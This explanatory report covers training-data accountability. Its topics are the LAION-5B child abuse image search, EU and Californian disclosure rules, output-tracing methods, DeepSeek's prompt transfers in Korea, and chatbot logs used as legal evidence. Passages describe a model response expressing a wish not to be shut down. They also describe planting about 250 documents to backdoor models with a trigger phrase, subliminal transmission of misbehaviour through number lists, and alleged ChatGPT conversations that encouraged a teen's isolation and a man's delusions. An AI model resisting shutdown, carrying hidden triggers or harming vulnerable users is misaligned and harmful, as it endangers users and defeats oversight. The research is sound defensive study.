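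An exact fingerprint is a checksum, like the one that identified Tesla's missing crash file, so it won't match an altered copy. A perceptual fingerprint, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, depends on what the image looks like, so a resized copy should still match. Neither kind can find an image that nobody has catalogued.

Thiel described the search in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. Microsoft's PhotoDNA service accepted five images per second by default, so checking the whole index would have taken about 37 years. From September 2023, Thiel's team therefore used the captions and scores in the index to select the entries most likely to be illegal. PhotoDNA fetched and checked those images, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reviewed the matches. The team then looked for entries that resembled the confirmed ones, and used a classifier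 from the child safety group Thorn to look for abuse images missing from the lists. Finally, it compared the exact fingerprints in the index with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). The researchers did not view any abuse images, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports that the team found 3,226 suspected items, of which outside organisations validated 1,008, or about one for every 5.8 million entries. The true number was probably higher, because about 30% of the links the team checked no longer worked, and some of those images may have been online when developers downloaded them for training. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the total could be two to five times what the team had found.

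### The withdrawal and the cleaned version

LAION withdrew the index on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published its report. LAION (2024) complains that it heard about the findings from Bloomberg a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Security researchers usually give a system's maintainers time to fix a flaw before making it public. The complaint seems fair, but LAION had had other warnings. According to 404 Media, its leaders had used public chats to discuss the possibility of such material as early as 2021.

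Deleting only the links to child abuse images would have exposed them, because anyone with the old version of the index could have identified those links by comparing the two versions. LAION therefore also removed tens of millions of other entries, mostly ones that its software had rated as very likely to be sexual, to hide the illegal links among them.

To find the links, LAION compared 16.2 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and more from Thiel, with fingerprints of its own images. It had calculated the latter in early 2023 to stop attackers from swapping the pictures behind its links. LAION matched 2,236 links, including Stanford's 1,008, without opening any of them, and released the cleaned index as Re-LAION-5B on 30 August 2024.

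LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says it refutes claims of many thousands, but the bound covers only material that the two organisations already knew about. LAION matched exact fingerprints, so it would have missed a resized copy of a known image unless the copy was among the millions of other entries it removed.

### Why this did not repair the models

Deleting a link from a dataset's index doesn't undo the changes that the image has already made to a trained generator's weights. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that when LAION released the clean version, Thiel praised the improvement but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". One of these was an older version of Stable Diffusion that Stanford had called the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. Runway removed it from the model-sharing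 site Hugging Face only the day before LAION's release, eight months after the Stanford report. By then people had had plenty of time to copy it, and Thiel had estimated that there were probably thousands of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Retraining the models without the illegal images might not have been enough either. The Stanford report, quoted by 404 Media, says that these images probably had some influence on the models, but that a model can also produce abuse images by combining what it has learned about children and about sexual activity. Thiel therefore also blamed the developers' decision to train on both explicit images and pictures of children. The search found illegal images in the data, but it couldn't measure how much they had contributed to what the models could do.

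### What closed datasets hide

Thiel told Hendrix that the search was possible only because the developers had been open about their training data, and that he suspected other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees. Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen had all disclosed that they trained on parts of LAION-5B, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025). Developers have since become more cautious, which is understandable, since the organisation that had published its data was the one caught up in a scandal. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* says it is now hard to tell how much current image generators rely on LAION's data.

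A company can also search its own data in private. In 2025 Amazon reported hundreds of thousands of suspected abuse images it had found in material gathered for AI training, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). It removed them before training its models, which is better than finding them afterwards, as happened with LAION-5B. Many of the images Amazon reported were probably false alarms, because it set its detection threshold low.

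But NCMEC, which received the reports, called them "inactionable". They contained almost nothing about where the images came from, so NCMEC couldn't get them taken down or help the police find the children. Amazon said it didn't have this information because of how it sourced the data. If that is right, Amazon was not keeping the sources secret but had no record of them. Other companies sent far fewer reports but included enough detail to pass on. LAION-5B, the open dataset, listed a web address for each image.

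### What the EU makes providers publish

Since 2 August 2025, providers that release a new general-purpose model in the EU have had to publish a summary of its training data. Models already on the market have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what providers must disclose, and the amount of detail depends on the source:

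| Source of the data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, with a link; a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has any, and whether they are text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Data scraped from the web | The crawlers, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
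| Users' data | Whether it trained on them, and which services they came from |
| AI-generated data | The models that produced them, if those are on the market; information about any others |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as images, that the provider used. Small companies can list fewer domain names. Providers must also describe in general terms how they removed illegal content, but they don't have to list individual works or reveal the proportions in which they mixed their sources. They report the total amount of text by choosing one of three ranges, the middle of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

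The rules require less detail about data that a provider collects itself than about public datasets, which outsiders can examine more easily. A provider that trained an image generator mainly on LAION-5B would have to name and link to the dataset, so a researcher could repeat Stanford's search. If the provider had collected the same pictures with its own crawler, it would only have to list domain names. The list would probably include the mainstream social media sites where Stanford found some of the abuse images, but it would not show which pictures from those sites the provider had used.

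### The first summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for published summaries in January 2026. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They did find four from smaller developers, along with a similar document from Microsoft, and scored all five on up to 242 points:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
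|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

Microsoft's document left out the section on users' data. Where it should have said whether Microsoft had used certain data, it stated that the company follows all relevant laws on personal information. Microsoft had not labelled the document as its official summary, though, so the company may not have intended it as one.

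A high score mostly shows that a developer filled in the form properly. Bria AI scored well partly because it trained only on licensed data, and the form requires very little information about such data. A reader also cannot tell from a well-written summary whether the developer left something out.

Enforcement seems to have had an effect. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines as high as those for failing to disclose a chatbot (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Five days later the AI Accountability Lab counted 39 summaries (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). On 24 August the Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).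 The office can check whether a provider completed the summary correctly, but it will not check whether the provider used any particular work.

### California's law and the case for secrecy

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets covering twelve topics, according to a court order quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics include where the data came from, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). California requires nothing like the EU's list of domain names, so a developer might comply with only a page of general statements.

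xAI sued to block the law three days before it took effect. It argued that its datasets are trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argued that the law violates its right to free speech. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues, because xAI had not yet shown that it was likely to win, as Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports. xAI then asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, to overturn a decision that it called "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. No ruling on the appeal appears to have followed by early December.

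Developers have reasonable grounds for keeping some details of their training data secret. They spend a lot of money working out which data to use and in what proportions, and competitors could copy a published mix for free. A detailed list of sources could also help someone plant harmful documents where a developer would collect them.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own secrets. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, supports California in the appeal. One of its lawyers argues in *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* that the companies building these systems shouldn't also decide what the public gets to know about them.

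Developers have a strong argument for keeping their exact recipe secret, but neither law requires them to publish it. They have a much weaker argument for keeping secret the fact that a dataset contains personal information, which would be of little use to a competitor. Where details are sensitive, a developer could show them to an auditor instead of the public, much as Europe's highest court lets a credit agency show its trade secrets to an authority. Fingerprint matching suits this arrangement because an auditor could check a closed dataset against a list of known abuse images and publish only the number of matches.

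### Tracing an output by matching text

Even with access to every training document, explaining an output requires working out which documents mattered. One way is to search the data for the model's own words. The Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, publishes the training data of its OLMo language models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu et al., 2025) describes a tool that compares an OLMo answer with trillions of tokens of this data within seconds. Its index sorts every position in the data by the text that follows it, so a program can look up any phrase as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. The tool finds passages of the answer that appear word for word in the data, keeps the longest and most unusual ones, and shows documents that contain them.

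Suppose a model says that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat after "boiling it twice in salted water". The developer might use the tool to find a post on a foraging forum that gave exactly this advice. They could then remove the post from future training data and look for others by the same author.

If the model had learned the advice from a French website, or had reworded it, the search would miss the source. It could also return pasta recipes that mention salted water but not mushrooms. Even the forum post might not be the cause, since the model could have given the same answer without it. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a match as proof that a document caused the output. The method also needs the complete training data, so nobody outside the company can use it on a closed model.

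### Estimating influence

The most direct way to find out whether the forum post mattered would be to train the model again without it, but this is far too expensive to do for every suspicious document. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), estimate the result without retraining. They estimate how an output would change if one training example, *z*, had slightly more or less weight:

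Influence of *z* on output *f* = −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*z*)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- **∇*L*(*z*)** describes how the model's error on the example changes as each weight in the network changes. Training reduces error, which is why the formula has a minus sign.
- ***H*⁻¹** adjusts for the rest of the training data. *H* measures how sharply the average error rises when the weights move away from their trained values, so a weight that the other data hold firmly in place will move less.
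- **∇*f*** describes how the output changes as each weight changes.

A model with only one weight, *w*, shows how this works. It predicts a rent of *w* for every flat, and it is trained on three flats that cost €700, €800 and €1,500 a month. If the error on each flat is half the squared difference between its rent and *w*, training sets *w* to the average rent, €1,000. For the €1,500 flat, ∇*L* is 1,000 − 1,500 = −500. Both *H* and ∇*f* are 1, so the flat's influence is 500.

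Removing one flat out of three means reducing its weight by a third, so the formula predicts that the rent will fall by 500 ÷ 3, or about €167, to €833. The average of the other two flats is actually €750. The formula underestimates the fall because it is designed for small changes, and removing a third of the data is a large one, but with a thousand flats the estimate would be very close.

For a large language model, *H* would be a table with billions of rows and columns, too large for any computer to hold. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used an approximation that worked on models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one test, they looked for the training texts that most influenced a response expressing a wish not to be shut down. For the largest model, these included science fiction about machines that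 want to survive, which a search for matching text would probably have missed. For a much smaller model, the most influential texts mainly shared words with the conversation.

The estimates are still rough. The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible error, which large models generally don't reach. Basu, Pope and Feizi found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021) that the estimates can be poor for deep networks. Calculating them also takes so much computation that Grosse and colleagues could search only part of the training data. They found that influence was often spread over a great many texts, so an investigator looking for one responsible document may instead find thousands that each contributed a little.

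### How much an inspection can miss

Both methods start from an output that somebody has noticed, so an investigator can't use them to trace a fault that appears only in rare circumstances until someone notices it. Very little data may be enough to cause such a fault. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on ordinary text with a few planted documents meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a particular phrase.

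About 250 planted documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size, although the largest model learned from more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to attack. For the largest model, the planted text was only 0.00016% of the total.

Gibberish is fairly harmless, and the researchers chose it partly because it is easy to measure. They did not show that so few documents could produce more complicated behaviour, or that the same number would work on the much larger models that companies sell. But 250 documents would fit easily on one small website, and that site could be missing from the EU's list of domain names even if the provider completed the summary correctly.

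Those documents would at least look strange to anyone who opened them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues describe a case where reading the data would not help. They told a language model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers, then trained a second copy of the same model on those lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy chose owls about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training, although the lists never mentioned animals.

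The same thing happened with a more worrying trait. The researchers trained a model to misbehave, had it write lists of numbers, and removed any numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to about a tenth of the ordinary questions it was asked, while models trained on numbers from well-behaved models almost never did.

The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different origins. This suggests that the numbers reflect small peculiarities in the first model's weights, rather than a hidden meaning that a reader could learn to recognise. When a near-identical model learns to imitate the numbers, its weights move in the same direction. Cloud and colleagues prove a version of this mathematically for a single small training step.

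The shared-origin condition limits the risk from other companies' data, but it is easy to meet within one company, since developers often train new models on text that their earlier ones wrote. Records of where data came from are more useful here than inspection of the data. If an auditor knows that a list of numbers came from a model that later turned out to misbehave, they have good reason to test every model trained on that list for the same fault, even if the numbers look harmless. The EU's summary provides part of this record, because a provider must name any model on the market that generated its training data, though it can describe an unreleased model in more general terms.

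## DeepSeek in South Korea: following users' data to other companies

After training, a chatbot still collects data through users' prompts, and users rarely know which companies receive it. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek was sending South Korean users' prompts to a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Users learned of this from the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), South Korea's data protection regulator.

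### From the launch to the findings

DeepSeek launched its app in South Korea on 15 January 2025, with a privacy policy in Chinese and English only. On 31 January the PIPC sent the company a formal inquiry. According to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), it had to use email because DeepSeek had no representative in the country. The PIPC asked who was responsible for the data, what DeepSeek collected and why (Digital Policy Alert, *Personal Information Protection Committee opened investigation into DeepSeek’s data processing practices*).

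The PIPC also analysed the app's communications itself. On 17 February it announced that when people used DeepSeek, "their information was being passed on to ByteDance as well", according to The Korea Daily's *Korea suspends DeepSeek app downloads over user data transfer to ByteDance*. The PIPC could not yet say which data ByteDance had received.

By then the app had been missing from Korean app stores for two days. The PIPC had recommended a suspension, and DeepSeek agreed, acknowledging that its consideration of Korean privacy law had been "somewhat lacking", according to a press release quoted by Fortune (2025). But the suspension only stopped new downloads. Anyone who already had the app could keep using it, and the PIPC could only urge them to be careful.

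The PIPC reported on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States between 15 January and 15 February. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) puts the number of users at about 1.5 million. Nam Seok, who led the PIPC's investigation bureau, pointed out that ChatGPT and similar services also send data abroad. DeepSeek differed because it "failed to inform users or obtain permission", he said in a briefing reported in Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025).

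One of the Chinese companies, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, received the full text of prompts along with information about users' devices, networks and apps. DeepSeek replied that Volcano was a separate legal entity from ByteDance, which would hardly reassure users who had not heard about either company. DeepSeek also said it had sent the data to improve security and the user interface. Those purposes might justify sending a phone's model or a crash report, but the PIPC concluded that neither required whole prompts. DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April, so existing users' prompts apparently kept going to Volcano for most of the suspension.

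The PIPC issued corrective recommendations under Korean law that DeepSeek establish a legal basis for its overseas transfers, have the prompts held by Volcano destroyed immediately, and publish its privacy policy in Korean. If DeepSeek accepted these recommendations within ten days, they would gain the force of an order, and it would have 60 days to report on its progress. The PIPC also made weaker, advisory recommendations on security and on deleting data from children under 14. DeepSeek had officially excluded these children but did not check users' ages.

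### How investigators find such a flow

A privacy policy is the easiest evidence to obtain, but it only proves what a company told its users. DeepSeek's policy omitted the transfers it was making to Volcano. It also listed the collection of "keystroke patterns and rhythms", which the company later told the PIPC it had never done. DeepSeek said it had drafted that clause before deciding what data to collect.

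An investigator can also watch what the app does, usually by installing it on a test phone and routing the phone's traffic through a computer that records every connection. Even if the traffic is encrypted, the recording shows which servers the phone contacted, when, and roughly how much data it sent. To read the contents, the investigator installs a certificate on the phone so that the app accepts the recording computer in place of the real server. The computer can then decrypt the data, save a copy and send it on to the real server. Some apps reject such certificates, so the investigator has to modify the app or do without the contents.

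If an investigator types an unusual sentence into the app and then finds it in data going to one of Volcano's addresses, the app must have sent the prompt there. *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that investigators detected "silent API calls" (automatic requests that the user doesn't see) to ByteDance's servers.

But an address doesn't show who can read the data. Cloud companies rent out servers, so a server at Volcano's address might have been one that only DeepSeek could access, or part of a service that Volcano's own staff ran.

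Outside investigators also can't see where data goes after it reaches the first server, because they can monitor only the phone's own connections. If DeepSeek's server forwards a prompt to another company, the text goes from one data centre to another without passing through the phone. An investigator who sees the app contact only DeepSeek therefore can't conclude that no other company has the prompt.

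To learn more, a regulator has to question the company, which can name the other recipients and explain why it sends them data, but can also leave a recipient out. DeepSeek gave the PIPC documents about its overseas transfers, which is probably why the PIPC could report much more in April than in February.

Investigators can test the answers by inspecting records. Server logs can show individual transmissions, and contracts can show what a recipient was allowed to do with the data. Invoices also help because another company wrote them, and a payment to a firm missing from the list of recipients needs explaining. But DeepSeek's records can't establish what Volcano did with the prompts after receiving them. Investigators would need Volcano's own records for that, and a regulator in Seoul has little power to demand them from a company in Beijing.

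### A map of one prompt

A data-flow map lists each place that data goes and who controls it. Suppose Ms Han asks a chatbot to help her write to her employer about taking leave for cancer treatment. Her prompt might pass through seven steps:

| Step | What happens | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| App | Her phone sends the prompt, with details of the device and network | The time, the app version and every server that version contacts |
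| Host | A cloud company's computers receive the prompt | A log entry with a request number; a contract stating the company's legal name, the country and its staff's access |
| Model | The model, which another company may run, writes a reply | The model version, who ran it and what text it received |
| Analytics | Software reports how she uses the app | The recipient, the purpose and each type of data in the report |
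| Safety review | A filter flags the prompt and a person reads it | The reason for the flag, the reviewer's employer and when the reviewer opened it |
| Storage | The provider saves the conversation and makes backups | The location of each copy, who opened it and when the provider deleted it |
| Training | The provider adds the conversation to a dataset for a later model | Her opt-out setting that day, the dataset version and every model trained on it |

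The same request number should appear at every step. Without it, an investigator might learn that an analytics company received 40,000 prompts on Tuesday but not whether Ms Han's was among them.

It is better to leave the prompt out of the records, because each log would otherwise be another copy of her diagnosis. It is enough to record the type of data, the recipient and the purpose. An entry at DeepSeek that listed "full prompt text" as the data and "improving the interface" as the purpose would have looked odd to anyone who checked it.

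*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes a similar chain of records, with an entry each time one AI agent hands information to another. It also distinguishes information a system collects from information it infers, generates or remembers. This matters for Ms Han if the chatbot saves a note for future conversations, such as "the user is seriously ill". The note is about her health but may not contain any words she typed, so a search for her prompt could miss it.

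The map also separates two events that people often both call sending data abroad. Ms Han's phone sends a prompt to a foreign provider, which collects the data directly from her, and the provider then passes the prompt to a second company that does analytics. Christakis and Raj argue that some European authorities blurred this distinction with DeepSeek. In their view, the GDPR's special rules on international transfers don't apply when a foreign company collects data directly from Europeans, although its rules on transparency and security still do.

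Training is the hardest step to reverse. DeepSeek used prompts to develop its models, and it gave users no way to refuse until 17 March 2025. Opting out after that date would keep a user's prompts out of future training but would not change models already trained, just as LAION's deletion of links did not. In another case, in January 2025, the PIPC ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a customer-scoring model built on data it had received without users' consent (PIPC, 2025). The published measures against DeepSeek include no such order. A regulator can order a model's destruction only if it knows which models were trained on which data, so the last record in the table may matter most.

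### The harm shown and the harm feared

The PIPC showed that DeepSeek had given users' private text to other companies without telling the users. This harmed their privacy even if nobody at Volcano read the text, because people tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and quarrels, and these users had no say in who else received what they wrote. Nobody has shown that Volcano misused the text or that any user lost money.

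The security concern was that the Chinese state could use DeepSeek's data for espionage. Several South Korean ministries blocked the app on their internal networks in early February (The Korea Times, *Korea advises caution over DeepSeek use due to security concerns*, 2025), more than two months before the PIPC published its findings. The US Navy had banned it on 24 January, before the PIPC sent its questions. In response to the April findings, China's Foreign Ministry denied that the government asks companies to collect data illegally, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea data protection authority finds DeepSeek breached data privacy rules*.

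The PIPC found security weaknesses in the service, including problems with access to DeepSeek's development systems, and DeepSeek fixed them during the inspection. It did not report that Chinese officials had obtained Koreans' prompts. This is weak evidence that they hadn't, because if officials had asked Volcano for data, the request would appear only in Volcano's records or the officials' own. Blocking the app in ministries was still reasonable, because civil servants could easily use another chatbot and a leaked state secret can't be taken back. But the blocks were precautions and don't prove that spying took place.

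### Italy's ban and the Korean follow-up

Italy's data protection authority moved faster than the PIPC. It sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January 2025, and the company replied the next day that it had removed its app from Italian app stores and that the GDPR didn't apply to it. The authority found that people in Italy could still use the website. On 30 January it banned DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data, and the ban was still in force a year later.

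The PIPC learned more by negotiating, including where the prompts had gone, and got DeepSeek to stop sending them to Volcano. Christakis and Raj suggest that DeepSeek co-operated partly because the PIPC had a reputation for tough enforcement and partly because DeepSeek wanted the Korean market. A regulator without those advantages might have had to choose between banning the service and doing nothing. The Korean approach also left existing users exposed during the talks, which an effective ban would have prevented.

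DeepSeek's app returned to Korean app stores on 28 April, four days after the findings, with a privacy policy in Korean. Nam had said that the company could decide when to resume. The PIPC was still waiting for documents and had not verified that Volcano had deleted the prompts, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. Documents may be the best proof available, but they can't rule out another copy. There appears to have been no public confirmation of the deletion since.

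In May 2025 the PIPC met Chinese officials to call for personal data to be managed safely. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the investigation as concluded on 27 November 2025, the day the case featured in the final of a competition for good public administration.

The PIPC later checked on companies whose privacy policies had received poor ratings in its 2025 evaluation. On 9 September 2026 it told DeepSeek and four others, including OpenAI, to improve how they handle personal data, according to NewsTomato's *개인정보 문의에 외국어 회신…개보위, 뤼튼·오픈AI 등 개선권고* (2026). DeepSeek had been answering Korean users' privacy enquiries in Chinese, which many of them would have needed translated.

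## Chatbot conversations as evidence: retention, privacy and lawsuits

On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted, so for part of that year many ChatGPT users couldn't have their conversations erased. The New York Times and other news organisations were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they thought some of the deleted conversations might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles.

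### The order to keep deleted conversations

OpenAI normally erases a deleted conversation from its systems within 30 days. Wang's *Order* (2025) required it to "preserve and segregate" everything it would otherwise have deleted, even if a privacy law might require deletion. At a hearing in January, Wang had refused a request for wholesale preservation and asked whether OpenAI could set deleted conversations apart or anonymise them. By May the company still had not said that it would.

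According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as most businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's models. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or businesses whose agreements stop OpenAI from storing their data at all.

The news organisations argued that people who use ChatGPT to read articles without paying are more likely to delete the conversation to hide it. In its formal objection, OpenAI (2025) replied that the news organisations had no evidence for this. It added that people tell ChatGPT about their finances, relationships and illnesses, and that a court should not override their choices because of speculation. On 26 June the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order and called the news organisations' theory a "permissible inference", according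 to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

The theory was weak, since people have many other reasons to delete a conversation, but nobody could have tested it after OpenAI had erased the evidence. Keeping a small random sample of the deleted conversations would probably have been enough, and OpenAI could have erased the rest as usual.

OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted conversations ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the court approved in October. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still requires OpenAI to keep the deleted conversations it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI may therefore still have a conversation that a user in Ohio deleted in June 2025. The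 company says a small legal and security team controls access to the saved data.

### The sample of 20 million conversations

The news organisations also wanted to examine conversations that users had not deleted. *When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) reports that OpenAI keeps tens of billions of these in the ordinary course of business. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that the news organisations first demanded 1.4 billion. They later asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI drew the sample at random from conversations between December 2022 and November 2024 and used software to remove names, passwords and other identifying details.

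OpenAI then refused to hand over the whole sample. In *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), the company says it offered to search the sample and provide only the relevant conversations. The news organisations dismissed its concern for privacy as "simply a pretext" (News Plaintiffs, 2025). Their objection to the offer was reasonable, because they would have had to trust a search run by the company they were suing. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. He found that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the conversations, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

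Removing identifying details such as names does not always make a conversation anonymous, because someone who describes a rare illness, a job and a small town may still be recognisable. But removing too much makes the evidence useless. The logs OpenAI produced in December 2025 contained more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per conversation, and Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI produced a less redacted version in January. In March Wang ordered it to hand over another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

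In July the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI for how it had handled the evidence. They allege that:

- OpenAI went on deleting conversations after the May 2025 order
- these deletions forced it to replace about 5% of the sample with other conversations
- it told the court that it could not search its logs for their articles, although it already had tools for such searches

An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*).

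OpenAI has since used the sample in its own defence. According to its *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), OpenAI's expert found only 24 cases of ChatGPT reproducing the news organisations' text word for word in the 20 million conversations, a rate of 0.00012%. OpenAI says the news organisations' own experts found even lower rates. At a rate of 0.00012%, ten billion conversations would include about 12,000 copies. The news organisations want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample at all.

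The sample also left out temporary and deleted chats, as the law firm Anderson Kill points out, so it can't be used to test the argument that led to the preservation order, that people who copy articles are more likely to delete the conversation. In September 2026 both sides asked the judge to rule in their favour before a possible trial (Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026)). No ruling on those requests or on the punishment appears to have followed by early December.

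### Two lawsuits over deaths

A lawsuit over a death may depend on one person's chatbot conversations. Adam Raine, after whom California named Adam's Law, talked to ChatGPT for months before he died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents found the conversations on his phone and sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT had harmful conversations with him and kept him from reaching out to people close to him, according to Fortune (2025).

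OpenAI responded that a "full reading" of his chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he first used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). Both accounts could be partly right, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and do harm in the next. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public cannot use them to compare the two accounts.

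The parents also rely on OpenAI's moderation records, which a family would not find on a phone. They allege that the company's software flagged hundreds of Adam's messages for self-harm, but that the company never ended the conversations or alerted anyone. If this is right, the flags show that the software detected the danger, but not whether any employee knew about it. For that, the court would need to see who received the flags and what OpenAI had instructed its staff and software to do with them.

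The estate of Suzanne Adams has had less evidence to work with. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. The estate sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions, including the belief that his mother was monitoring him and had tried to poison him.

Soelberg had posted some of his conversations online, and Fortune (2025) reports that these do not show him discussing plans to kill his mother or himself. The estate alleges that OpenAI refused to provide the rest and, according to Dataconomy, that the company cited a separate confidentiality agreement. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it would review the court filings.

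The missing conversations could help either side. They might contain a discussion of the killing, or show ChatGPT repeatedly telling Soelberg to see a doctor. He also chose which conversations to post, so the public ones may not be typical. In December 2025 only OpenAI could know what the missing ones contained. Neither case appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026.

### State lawsuits and the sale of Character.AI

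Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed in October. Their attorneys general, who enforce state consumer law, allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users. A few families' transcripts can show that ChatGPT sometimes failed, but the states will probably also want records of how often it failed and what OpenAI knew.

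States have sued Character.AI too. The company, which runs chatbots that play characters, had also faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and planned to auction its platform along with its users' data. Two days later, a coalition of attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale would have to address safety and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

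On 24 November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the sale. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarises what they said the buyer would get:

- chat histories and account details from more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million that belong to minors
- a link between each chat and the user's profile
- IP addresses, which can indicate roughly where a user is
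- risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged

According to the attorneys general, some of the chats were sexual, and in others users had confided in characters posing as therapists or doctors. Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the only bidder the company had named was a business created the day before Character.AI picked it. Users therefore had almost no way to judge who might soon own their conversations.

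Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in 2025 (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). It apparently kept their earlier conversations, and a year later these were part of an asset for sale.

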